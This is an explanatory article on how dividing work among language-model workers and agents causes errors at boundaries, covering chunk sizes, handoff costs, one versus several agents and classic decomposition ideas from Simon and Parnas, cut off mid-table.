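# Where to divide a task, and the errors that arise at the boundaries

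## What dividing a task means and which errors it causes

Dividing a task means splitting a job that is too large for one worker, handing out the parts, and combining the results. Publishers share a long translation among several translators, and software firms give each team its own part of a program. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work on whole books and large software projects, and engineers divide that work too, often among many copies of one model. Any such division separates things that depend on each other, which causes a handful of recognisable errors.

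### A story in two chunks

Take a story of four sentences:

> Ana hid the spare key under the blue flowerpot and told only her brother Luis. On Friday she drove to the coast alone. When she came home on Sunday, the key was gone. She telephoned him, and for a while neither of them spoke.

The task is to say whom Ana suspects and why. Anyone who reads all four sentences can answer that she suspects Luis, because nobody else knew about the flowerpot. We can divide the task by cutting the story after the second sentence and giving each half to a different reader.

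Each half is a *piece*, one part of a divided task, given to one worker. Many authors call it a *subtask*. These pieces are also *chunks*, because they are contiguous stretches of a document. The *boundary* is the place where one piece ends and another begins, here the gap between "alone" and "When". A *worker* is the person, model call or agent that handles one piece. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps with tools such as a file editor. The *aggregator* is the step that combines the workers' results into one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, call it the manager, and in their system it is one more call to the same model.

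The worker with the closing chunk knows that a key has vanished and that a woman has telephoned a man. The chunk doesn't give the man's name or show that he alone knew the hiding place. The worker with the opening chunk knows both facts but doesn't know that the key disappears. This is a *cross-boundary dependency*, something in one piece that a worker cannot do correctly without information from another.

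Whether the aggregator can still find the answer depends on the *interface*, the agreement about what the pieces pass to each other and in what form. If the workers agree to return one-sentence summaries, the opening worker might return "A woman hides a key and goes away for the weekend", which is accurate but leaves out Luis. A list of all the characters and what each of them knows would include Luis and what he knows, so the aggregator could connect this with the missing key. Clear interfaces seem to matter a good deal for present-day agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

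The workers could also take turns. The first worker finishes its part and writes a note, and the second continues from that note. This transfer is a *handoff*, and it loses details because the note is usually much shorter than the work behind it. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) construct a worst case in which an agent tosses a coin repeatedly and must carry the results forward in a note of fixed size. Eventually the note can't hold every toss, and the agent can't answer questions about the missing ones from the note. They suggest keeping the full record in a file that the agent can search. In their tests on realistic tasks, however, the *handoff cost*, the accuracy lost by starting from a note, was mostly small.

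A boundary is stricter for a language model than for a person, who can ask a colleague. Apart from what it learned in training, a model has only its *context*, which is all the text available to it when it produces an answer, including instructions, documents, its own earlier output and the results of any tools. The *context window* is the maximum size of the context. Models process text in *tokens*. Belcak and colleagues estimate that an English word averages about 1.33 tokens, so the story of the key is nearly 60 tokens long.

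### Why people divide tasks

One reason to divide a task is that it is too large for a single context window. This reason applies less often than it did, because windows have grown. Belcak and colleagues estimate that *War and Peace* takes about 753,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, one of the strongest now available. The two Testaments of the King James Bible, at roughly 1,043,000 tokens together, are slightly too long for it. Large technical projects far exceed any window. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how dozens of agents and one researcher wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The result ran to 13 million lines, which would fill thirteen one-million-token windows even at one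 token a line.

Other jobs fit, but the model does them less accurately as the text grows. This loss of accuracy is the *length cost*. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The leading models were close to perfect at recalling facts, but their accuracy fell with length on tasks that required them to keep track of changes. One of these tasks is the game with balls under cups. Each swap is easy to follow, but missing one can make everything after it wrong, and a longer input has more swaps to miss. The researchers told the models not to solve these puzzles by writing code, so the scores measure reading more than what an agent with a computer could do. Length also lowers accuracy when nothing in the text could confuse the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy dropped even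 when all the irrelevant text was replaced with blank space.

Dividing a task can also save time, because workers whose pieces do not depend on one another can work at the same time. The agents who first formalised Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. In a later experiment that Martin reports, a team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the larger team's advantage, because that team ran on a newer model and began with 47 lemmas (auxiliary results) that the earlier team had already proved.

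The Fermat project also shows the advantage of work that someone can check step by step. In the 11-day run, the agents kept each statement and its proof in a separate file that the computer could check independently. A faulty proof shows up in its own file, and one agent can repair it while the rest carry on. Few tasks have such an exact checker, but an editor will also find a wrong date more easily in a two-page piece with its sources attached than in a finished book.

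### The second-smallest number

Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list, which shows how a boundary can cause errors and how to prevent them. Suppose the list has only twelve numbers, and each of three workers gets four.

| Worker | Numbers in the chunk | Smallest | Two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41, 7, 88, 12 | 7 | 7, 12 |
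| B | 63, 95, 30, 58 | 30 | 30, 58 |
| C | 77, 26, 49, 84 | 26 | 26, 49 |

The right answer is 12. If each worker returns only the smallest number in its chunk, the aggregator receives 7, 30 and 26 and returns the second smallest of those, 26. All three workers find their minimum correctly and the aggregator sorts correctly, but the 12 never reaches the aggregator because it is in the same chunk as the 7.

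Passing the original question to the workers unchanged does no better. If we ask them for the second-smallest number, they return 12, 58 and 49, and the second smallest of those is 49.

If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the aggregator receives 7, 12, 30, 58, 26 and 49 and finds 12. This works for every list and for every way of cutting it, and the proof is short. Only one number in the whole list comes before the second smallest. So at most one number in its own chunk can come before it, which puts it among the two that its worker returns. The overall smallest number gets through for the same reason. The aggregator therefore holds the two smallest numbers of the whole list, and the larger of them is the answer. (If a number occurs twice, the workers need to know whether to count it twice. That belongs in the interface as well.)

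All three versions divide the task at the same points and among the same workers. Whether the boundary does harm depends on what passes across it.

The fault is easy to miss because the faulty version often works. It fails only when the two smallest numbers fall into the same chunk. In a randomly shuffled list of twelve, 3 of the 11 places left for the second-smallest number are in the smallest number's chunk, so the failure rate is 3/11, or about 27%. With 10,000 numbers in ten equal chunks, it is just under 10%. A developer who tried five of these longer lists would get five correct answers more often than not, and might reasonably conclude that the design was sound.

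In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner, which is an extra model call, rewrites the question for the workers. It changed "the second-smallest number" to "the two smallest numbers" on its own. They then tested a harder version, with a different rank to find each time, on lists of 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, found the right number in 11% of cases when it read the whole list and in 55% when workers read chunks of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was still far from 100% because a good interface cannot help a worker that misreads its own chunk.

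*Data Cube*, a database paper by Gray and colleagues, classifies calculations by how much information they need from each part of the divided data. The smallest value of a list can be found from the smallest value of each part. Finding the N smallest values takes N numbers from each part, and finding an average takes a sum and a count. These amounts stay fixed however large the parts are, but no fixed amount is enough for the median, the middle value of a sorted list. In the table above, the medians of the three chunks are 26.5, 60.5 and 63. The median of these is 60.5, but the median of all twelve numbers is 53.5.

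Even here, the workers don't have to send all their numbers if the interface allows a second round. The aggregator can ask how many numbers each worker has below 50. The replies are 3, 1 and 2, which add up to half the list. It then asks each worker for its nearest number on either side of 50, finds that 49 and 58 are the closest overall, and takes their midpoint, 53.5. The guess of 50 was lucky, but a poor guess would take only a few more rounds.

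*Factored cognition* is the research programme on how far small, mostly independent steps can replace reasoning by someone who sees the whole problem. Ought, a research organisation, worked on the idea from 2018. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, begins with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, who have 15 minutes each. The page then gives every assistant 100 more assistants and asks which tasks would still be out of reach. Small explicit steps also appealed to Ought because a supervisor can check each one directly, and the group later tested the idea in experiments.

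### Five kinds of boundary error

For numerical tasks, people can prove that an interface passes enough information between the parts. Such proofs are rare for prose or software, where people discover what information was missing when they find errors in the result.

An *unresolved reference* is a pronoun, name, defined term or cross-reference (such as "see section 4") whose target is in another piece. The "him" in the last sentence of Ana's story is one. Another would arise if a worker checking page 30 of a lease read that the tenant must leave "at the end of the Notice Period", but the definition, three months, was on page 2, in another worker's piece. A careful worker would report that the term is undefined, while a less careful one would assume the usual month. Assuming is worse because the guess looks like a finding to the aggregator.

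A *contradiction between pieces* arises when two workers answer the same question differently. For example, two writers split the work on an island guidebook, and chapter 3 recommends the winter ferry while chapter 7 warns that the ferry stops in October. Each chapter would pass a review by itself, so somebody has to read both to find the error.

Sometimes the division is unclear, which causes a *gap or duplicate*. An editor asks one worker for the history of a town "before the war" and another for its history "after the war". Nobody writes about the war, and both describe the refugees who arrived in its last month. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* relays a warning from Anthropic that agents also duplicate work and leave gaps when they don't have detailed task descriptions.

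An *outdated assumption* is a belief about another piece that was true when work began but has since become false. Suppose two agents are building a hotel's booking site. At nine o'clock, the agent working on the payment page checks how the database stores prices and finds whole euros. At ten, the other agent switches the database to cents, and by noon the page charges 4,000 euros for a 40-euro room. A better note at nine would not have prevented this, because the information was correct then. The payment agent needed to be told about the change at ten. Early attempts at the Fermat proof had a similar problem. Martin recounts that they failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and that the effort recovered once a shared record showed everyone which statements still needed a proof.

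The last kind is *a requirement on the whole that no worker was given*. Suppose a funder accepts applications of up to ten pages. Five workers each write a section of a sensible three pages, and the application comes to fifteen. Companies can build this error into how they organise their teams. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on Anthropic's advice to use fewer agents, describes a typical problem in which every team improves its own agent's score while nobody measures the overall result. A page limit can be divided among the workers, at two pages a section, but a requirement that the application make one continuous argument can't be, so someone has to read the whole application to check it.

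## Deciding whether to divide, and how large the pieces should be

Every boundary brings a risk of such errors, so dividing a task helps only if smaller pieces improve the workers' accuracy enough to outweigh that risk. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, write this condition as an inequality. If a task succeeds only when all its pieces succeed, dividing helps when the product of the pieces' success rates exceeds the success rate of the undivided task. Suppose a model plans a whole trip correctly 60% of the time. If the task is divided into five pieces that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, so dividing doesn't help. If each piece succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 77% of the time.

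The inequality does not specify how a worker's success rate depends on the size of its piece. Xu and colleagues studied this for chunks of a document that workers read in parallel. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, studied it for sequential steps.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

Xu and colleagues trace the shortfall of a divided system to three losses. Suppose, for example, that a perfect summary of a long report would score 100 points, but the summary scores only 90 even when every worker returns perfect notes on its chunk and the best possible aggregator combines them. The missing 10 points are the loss from dependence between chunks. With the same perfect notes but the actual aggregator, the score falls to 81, and those 9 points are the aggregator's error. With the workers' actual notes as well, it falls to 54, and those 27 points are worker error, which includes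 the errors caused by the length of the chunks.

The shares of the score kept at each stage are 90/100, 81/90 and 54/81. Multiplied together they give 54/100, the share that the whole system keeps. In Xu and colleagues' notation, where ρ is a share kept, the formula is

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model).

When all three losses are small, the total loss is roughly their sum. Smaller chunks or better models can reduce worker error, which is the largest loss in this example. However much the models improve, only a different division or interface can reduce the loss from dependence, as in the search for the second-smallest number.

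The three losses are harder to separate in practice. Xu and colleagues could not observe them directly and inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size. They also compared plain instructions with instructions that a planner had rewritten, and counted the difference as aggregator error. But the rewriting also changed what the workers returned, so under the paper's own definitions part of the difference should count as dependence.

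They distinguish three situations. In some tasks, all the losses are small and chunk size hardly matters. In others, most of the loss comes from length, and dividing helps. Where most of the loss comes from dependence between chunks, a divided system stays below the best possible score however good its models are.

Xu and colleagues also prove that dividing a long enough text gives a lower loss than processing it whole, provided that the loss on the whole text grows faster than in proportion to its length while the loss per chunk stays bounded. Some models' performance does drop this abruptly. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had to look up a value in a long list of random pairs, it was right every time up to 32,000 tokens, 91% of the time at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000. GPT-4o made no mistakes at any of these lengths, so if dividing ever helps it on this task, the list would have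 to be longer than 128,000 tokens.

### Chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens

In the main tests, the researchers cut 128,000-token inputs for six tasks into equal chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are accuracies, except for open questions and summaries, where they measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Whole text at once | Chunks of 1,000 | Best chunk size tried | Chunks of 64,000 |
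|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) | 0.91 |
| Finding the number of a given rank | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) | 0.39 |
| Open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 (4,000) | 0.31 |
| Summarising | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) | 0.21 |
| Naming a masked character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) | 0.17 |

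Dividing at the best size improved results on five of the six tasks. These gains are slightly overstated, because picking the best of seven sizes partly rewards luck. For the open questions, whether dividing helped depended on the size, since chunks of 1,000 and 64,000 tokens both did worse than the undivided text. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so the score of 0.23 for the whole text is no better than guessing.

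The exception is the last task, in which the model reads a script with one character's name masked and must identify the character. The clues lie in how the characters talk to one another across many scenes, and a worker with 1,000 tokens sees perhaps one exchange. Accuracy rose with chunk size but never exceeded accuracy on the undivided text. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, scoring 12% with the smallest chunks, 18% with the best chunk size and 19% with the whole script. Neither model was good at the task even with the whole script, so little can be inferred from these figures about how much accuracy a capable model would lose when the script is divided.

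A common remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence near a boundary appears in both. Xu and colleagues found that an overlap of 1,000 tokens helped Llama 3.1 70B little. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, the score for open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, the summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25, and the masked-character score stayed at 0.07. An overlap can only reconnect things close together on either side of a boundary. It also gives the aggregator two accounts of the same passage, which may conflict.

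All these models date from 2024. Newer ones handle length better, but some still lose accuracy. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in a single answer and scored only the last problem. All five open models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when others came before it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better. Answers that hit the length limit counted as wrong, which may explain some of the decline. The study also tested only the effect of length and didn't divide the problems among workers.

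Jwalapuram and colleagues made a more direct comparison, which Anchan and Sen report. In the task, several investors' transactions are buried in long price tables, and the model has to follow each investor's dealings. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and returned the most common answer. An expert then designed a division with separate agents for each investor, which raised the score to 96.5 and cost about 16% more. The same division raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen argue that shorter contexts can't help a model that often fails even when its context is short.

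### Choosing a chunk size from a few documents

The best size depends on the model as well as the task. For the multiple-choice questions, it was 4,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B and 8,000 with Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest running the whole divided system on three to ten randomly chosen documents for each candidate size, then keeping the size with the highest average score. With seven sizes and five documents each, that takes only 35 runs.

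They checked the method against a full search on the two tasks below. Each cell gives the score over all the documents at the size the trial picked, and that size in thousands of tokens.

| Task and model | 3 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, GPT-4o mini | 0.38 (64) | 0.42 (32) | 0.42 (32) | 0.42 (32) |
| Open questions, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 (2) | 0.63 (16) | 0.63 (16) | 0.63 (16) |
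| Open questions, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.40 (2) | 0.48 (16) | 0.48 (8) | 0.48 (8 or 16) |
| Summaries, GPT-4o mini | 0.15 (16) | 0.14 (8) | 0.14 (8) | 0.15 (4 or 16) |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 (32) | 0.24 (16) | 0.28 (8) | 0.28 (8) |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.23 (8) | 0.29 (4) | 0.29 (4) | 0.29 (4) |

Three documents were too few, since the chosen size scored 0.04 to 0.08 below the best in five of the six rows. With five documents, the chosen size matched the best score in four rows. With ten, it did so in five and fell only 0.01 short in the sixth. Five or ten documents can be enough because the score tends to change fairly smoothly with chunk size, so a size next to the best one is usually nearly as good.

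The method still requires reference answers for the trial documents. Xu and colleagues also tested it only where length was the main problem. In a task like naming the masked character, it may be best not to divide the text at all, so it makes sense to include the undivided text among the candidates.

### How many steps to give each agent

In a long job done step by step, the context fills up with the job's history. Anchan and Sen describe the effect with a *failure curve*, which gives the chance that a step fails at each context length. Dividing the job gives each new agent a short context but adds the handoff cost, *h*.

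They express both penalties as −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is a chance of failure. When *p* is small, the penalty is almost equal to it (a 2% chance gives 0.0202), and the penalties for successive steps can be added. If the total is *G*, the whole job succeeds with probability e^(−*G*), assuming that steps fail independently and that one failed step spoils the job.

Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds *k* = 400. The negative natural log of a step's success probability is 0.002 plus λ = 0.000005 for every token in the context. The agent fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. They chose these numbers for illustration.

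Compare this with a chain in which every transaction goes to a fresh agent that starts from a note of *s* = 300 tokens, with a handoff cost of *h* = 0.02. At step *t*, the single agent carries 400(*t* − 1) tokens of earlier transactions that the fresh agent doesn't have, while the fresh agent carries the 300 tokens of the note. The single agent's extra cost is therefore 0.002(*t* − 1) − 0.0015. Averaged over all the steps after the first in a ledger of *L* transactions, this comes to 0.001*L* − 0.0015. The chain wins when this average is more than one handoff costs:

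0.001*L* − 0.0015 > 0.02, so *L* > 21.5.

The *crossover depth*, the shortest ledger on which the chain does better, is 22 transactions. In general, the chain does better when *L* is greater than 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*).

A handoff after every transaction is wasteful, however. If each agent handles *m* transactions, the handoff cost per transaction falls to about *h*/*m*. In exchange, the agents carry more history, which costs about λ*km*/2 per transaction. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

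*m* = √(2*h*/(λ*k*)) = √(0.04/0.002) = √20 ≈ 4.5.

For a ledger of 100 transactions, Anchan and Sen's formula for the total cost gives these chances of getting every step right:

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Making pieces twice the best length lowers the success rate by about a quarter, and making them four times the best length lowers it by more than two thirds. A rough estimate of *h* is therefore good enough, especially since the best length grows only with the square root of *h*, doubling when *h* quadruples. Better-sized pieces also make dividing worthwhile on shorter tasks. With these numbers, a single handoff halfway through already helps on a ledger of eight transactions.

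The result depends on the shape of the failure curve. If accuracy doesn't fall with length, λ is zero and every handoff is a pure loss. If a note can carry the job's complete state, as in a million-step puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved without an error, *h* is close to zero and single-step pieces make sense. If accuracy holds steady up to some length and then drops, each piece should be almost that long.

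Even for one model and one task, how much the failure rate rises with input length depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems that followed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most. The instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a fixed format. The model always included this line in the shortest version but omitted it from 25.5% of its answers in the longest, and most of those answers had the right number. A program that reads only the final line would count them all as failures. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, in which case the task would not need to be divided.

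### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then had the same model work through real ledgers. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release returns the money from a hold placed three to twelve steps earlier and identifies the hold only by its number. A reversal refers to an earlier deposit or withdrawal in the same way. The agent therefore has to get the amount from the earlier conversation or from a note. One system used a single agent for the whole ledger. The other gave each agent five transactions and a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions.

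They first measured the effects of long contexts and handoffs separately. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the effect of a handoff, they let an agent complete twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The agents with notes failed less often, on 2.0% of the scored steps compared with 5.2%, because their contexts were shorter. To isolate the effect of information lost in the note, the researchers subtracted the estimated benefit of the shorter context, which left *h* at 0.036. From these measurements they calculated a crossover at 10 transactions and a best piece length of 4.8, close to the five they had already chosen.

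Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. With 20 transactions, the single agent reached the correct final balance on 49 ledgers and the divided system on 64. With 50 transactions the figures were 4 and 18, and with 100 they were 0 and 10. On the longest ledgers, the divided system read about 0.2 million tokens per ledger, compared with 2 million for the single agent, which had to reread its growing conversation at every step.

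The forecasts were fairly accurate too. They used a slightly different measure that left out percentage fees, because a fee on an incorrect balance is wrong even if the agent calculates it properly. On this measure, the forecasts for the divided system were 61%, 27% and 7%, and the results were 69%, 24% and 11%. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast fixed in advance.

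The experiment used one model on one kind of task. All three ledger lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so it doesn't test the prediction that a single agent does better on short ledgers. The estimated loss from handoffs is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval, −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero, so the data don't establish that the notes lost anything. The notes were unusually good because they listed the last twelve transactions, and no release or reversal referred to anything earlier. An agent that doesn't know in advance how far back it will need to look will probably lose more.

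### One agent or several

The same trade-off explains much of the dispute over whether multi-agent systems are worth building. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that one agent with all the information can't do worse than a chain of agents that pass notes, because it could write the same notes for itself and then do what the next agent would have done. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can't add information about the answer.

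The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, however long it is. Tran and Kiela state this assumption and also test what happens when it doesn't hold. They first compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 42% correctly on average and chains of agents 38%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 43% and 39%, though systems in which agents debated one another reached 42%. Tran and Kiela then replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% were replaced, but the chain did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not put the chain ahead, so clutter alone may not be enough to justify several agents.

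*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of error into the part that would remain even if the planner used its information perfectly and the part that comes from using it badly. Anchan and Sen credit the paper with a theorem that, without new information from outside, no network of agents can outperform a central decision maker that has all the information and uses it perfectly. The theorem concerns only the first part. The added risk from length belongs to the second, so a divided system can still do better in practice.

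Tang and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of using several agents grows without limit as a task gets more steps. In their model, as Anchan and Sen describe it, several agents answer every step independently and an aggregator picks out a correct answer if there is one. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. Alone, it completes 50 steps without an error 0.5% of the time. With three independent answers at each step and a perfect aggregator, a step succeeds 99.9% of the time and all 50 succeed 95% of the time. But this is an argument for repeating work and has little to do with dividing it. The repetition also triples the number of calls, and copies of one model often make the same mistake, which more copies won't correct.

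Tran and Kiela's argument and Tang and colleagues' model both leave out the drop in a single agent's accuracy as its context grows. Tran and Kiela hold the amount of reasoning equal, while Tang and colleagues assume that extra answers are independent and use no additional budget. Whether to divide a job depends on how much accuracy the single agent loses as its context grows. If the loss is large enough, dividing can be more accurate even when both approaches have the same budget.

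In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. They found that coordination helps when it suits the structure of the task and otherwise does harm. Anchan and Sen report that the losses reached 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Predicting the gain for a new task remains difficult, because a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explained only 37% of the variation in cases not used to fit it.

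*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use still rose with every agent added, and the finding does not show how the number of agents affects the quality of the applications.

### Boundaries that cost different amounts

The formulas for piece length treat all boundaries the same. Anchan and Sen use the same *h* for every handoff. Xu and colleagues cut their texts into equal lengths so that any change in the score would reflect the size of the chunks and not the position of the cuts. These results can help someone decide how many boundaries a task should have, but not where to put them.

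In the ledger, a boundary between a hold and its release is riskier than one with no holds open, because the next agent can't return the money unless the note gives the amount. Moving the boundary by a few transactions could avoid this without changing the average length of the pieces.

The disadvantage of dividing a task also depends on which facts cross the boundary. Ao and colleagues give the example of a service centre that has room for eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. An agent who looks up the providers for a particular appointment could report whether one named provider is free, or whether any provider is free. Either report would be an accurate yes or no. A yes about the named provider completes the plan at once, while a yes about any provider is more likely but still requires the coordinator to open the record to find out whom to call.

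Who designs the division seems to matter too. Hsiao and colleagues gave models plans that split a task into ordered subtasks, and plans written by people generally helped more than those written by a model. In the test with the price tables, the expert's division added almost 40 points to GPT-5's score, while Anchan and Sen report that six automated systems added at most 6.6. Many of these systems had in effect only asked the same question several times. The expert had kept each investor's sequence of transactions together and put the boundaries between investors, whose transactions do not depend on one another's.

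## Finding the boundaries that separate the least

A boundary does the least harm where few dependencies cross it and those few are weak. The boundaries between investors meet this condition. The idea predates language models and goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who studied the structure of complex systems, and the computer scientist David Parnas, who studied how to divide the work of writing a program.

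### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly while the subsystems affect one another only weakly. The paper's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

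A table of heat flows shows where the rooms are. Here are made-up rates for four cubicles in a row, two in room A and two in room B:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 9 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | – | 9 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | – |

The large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the gap between the blocks is the natural boundary. Ando and Simon (1961) had worked out the mathematics the year before in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. The subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only through a summary of their state. In the building, one thermometer per room is enough once the temperature within each room has evened out. A boundary across weak links therefore also allows a small interface.

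Simon uses a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, to show how much work independence can save. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the dials can be solved separately, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

A small flow of heat has a small effect, but in many tasks a small flow of information can matter a great deal. In Ana's story, only a name and what that person knew have to cross the boundary, but nobody can answer the question without them. The philosopher Paul Cilliers similarly objects, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, that connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so it is hard to say in general that their effects will be small. The weight of a dependency should therefore reflect both how much information crosses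 and how much damage losing it would do.

### Parnas's index program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program indexes lines of text, such as titles, by repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end and then listing all the versions alphabetically. "The Old Harbour" also appears as "Old Harbour The" and "Harbour The Old", so a reader can find the title under any of its words.

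The usual division into modules, which Parnas defines as programmers' areas of responsibility, follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines into memory, others make the shifted versions, sort them and print them, and a fifth runs these four. The alternative adds a module that only stores lines. Every other module calls a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of line 8, so its programmer needn't know the storage format. The sorting module also has a function that returns, say, the tenth entry in alphabetical order, whether or not the program has already sorted the rest.

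Parnas lists five decisions that might well change later. The table gives the modules that each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Divided by processing step | Divided by design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each memory cell | all 5 | 1 |
| Storing an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | 3 | 1 |
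| Sorting the whole list in advance | sorting and printing | 1 |

Parnas recommends that designers divide a program by first listing the difficult design decisions and those likely to change, then confining each to one module whose interface reveals as little about it as possible. He concludes that starting from a flowchart is almost always wrong. The two methods could produce exactly the same running program, but they differ in what each programmer has to know while writing or changing it.

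Simon's weights describe how strongly the parts affect one another now, while Parnas also considers what will happen when one of them changes. The booking site would not have charged 4,000 euros for a room if a single module had handled the storage of prices, because the switch to cents would have affected only that module.

An interface can also specify too much. Parnas admits that the module for shifted lines specified their order, although no other module needed this. This ruled out a simpler version of the program that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

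Parnas bases his argument on one program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two. Undergraduate classes built the alternative version successfully, but Parnas doesn't measure errors or working time, and he concedes that the many small function calls could make the program slower. Other designers soon reached similar principles. According to *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), Stevens, Myers and Constantine, apparently unaware of Parnas's work, proposed considering *coupling* (roughly, the links between modules) and *cohesion* (roughly, the links within them).

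AI agent systems still often follow the flowchart. In a crafting game that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* used as a test, one agent researched the recipe and another crafted the item. The lookup was instantaneous, so only the crafting needed an agent. In a financial analysis, by contrast, separate agents studied the news, company filings and operations before a coordinator combined their findings. This division scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.

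### The cost of a division

A planner can apply these ideas by listing the subtasks and drawing an arrow from each one to every subtask that needs its result. The planner then weights each arrow by how much has to pass along it, and groups the subtasks so that the heavy arrows stay inside the groups. The last step is to find the longest chain of subtasks that have to wait for one another, since extra workers can't shorten it.

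Co-Coder, a 2026 system that divides programming projects among AI agents, combines the last two steps in one cost:

*T* = *W* + α*C*.

Here *W* is the longest chain of work, including any time a subtask waits for its worker to finish another. *C* is the total weight of the dependencies that cross boundaries, and α is the overhead of passing one unit of weight across a boundary.

Suppose a town council wants a report on rents. The subtasks are to transcribe interviews with tenants (A), analyse the interviews (B), collect rent figures (C) and write up the figures with one finding from the interviews (D). Each takes ten hours. B depends on A with a weight of 6, because the analysis draws on the transcripts in detail. D depends on C with a weight of 5 and on B with a weight of only 1. With α = 1, each unit of weight that crosses a boundary adds an hour.

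| Division | *W* | *C* | *T* |
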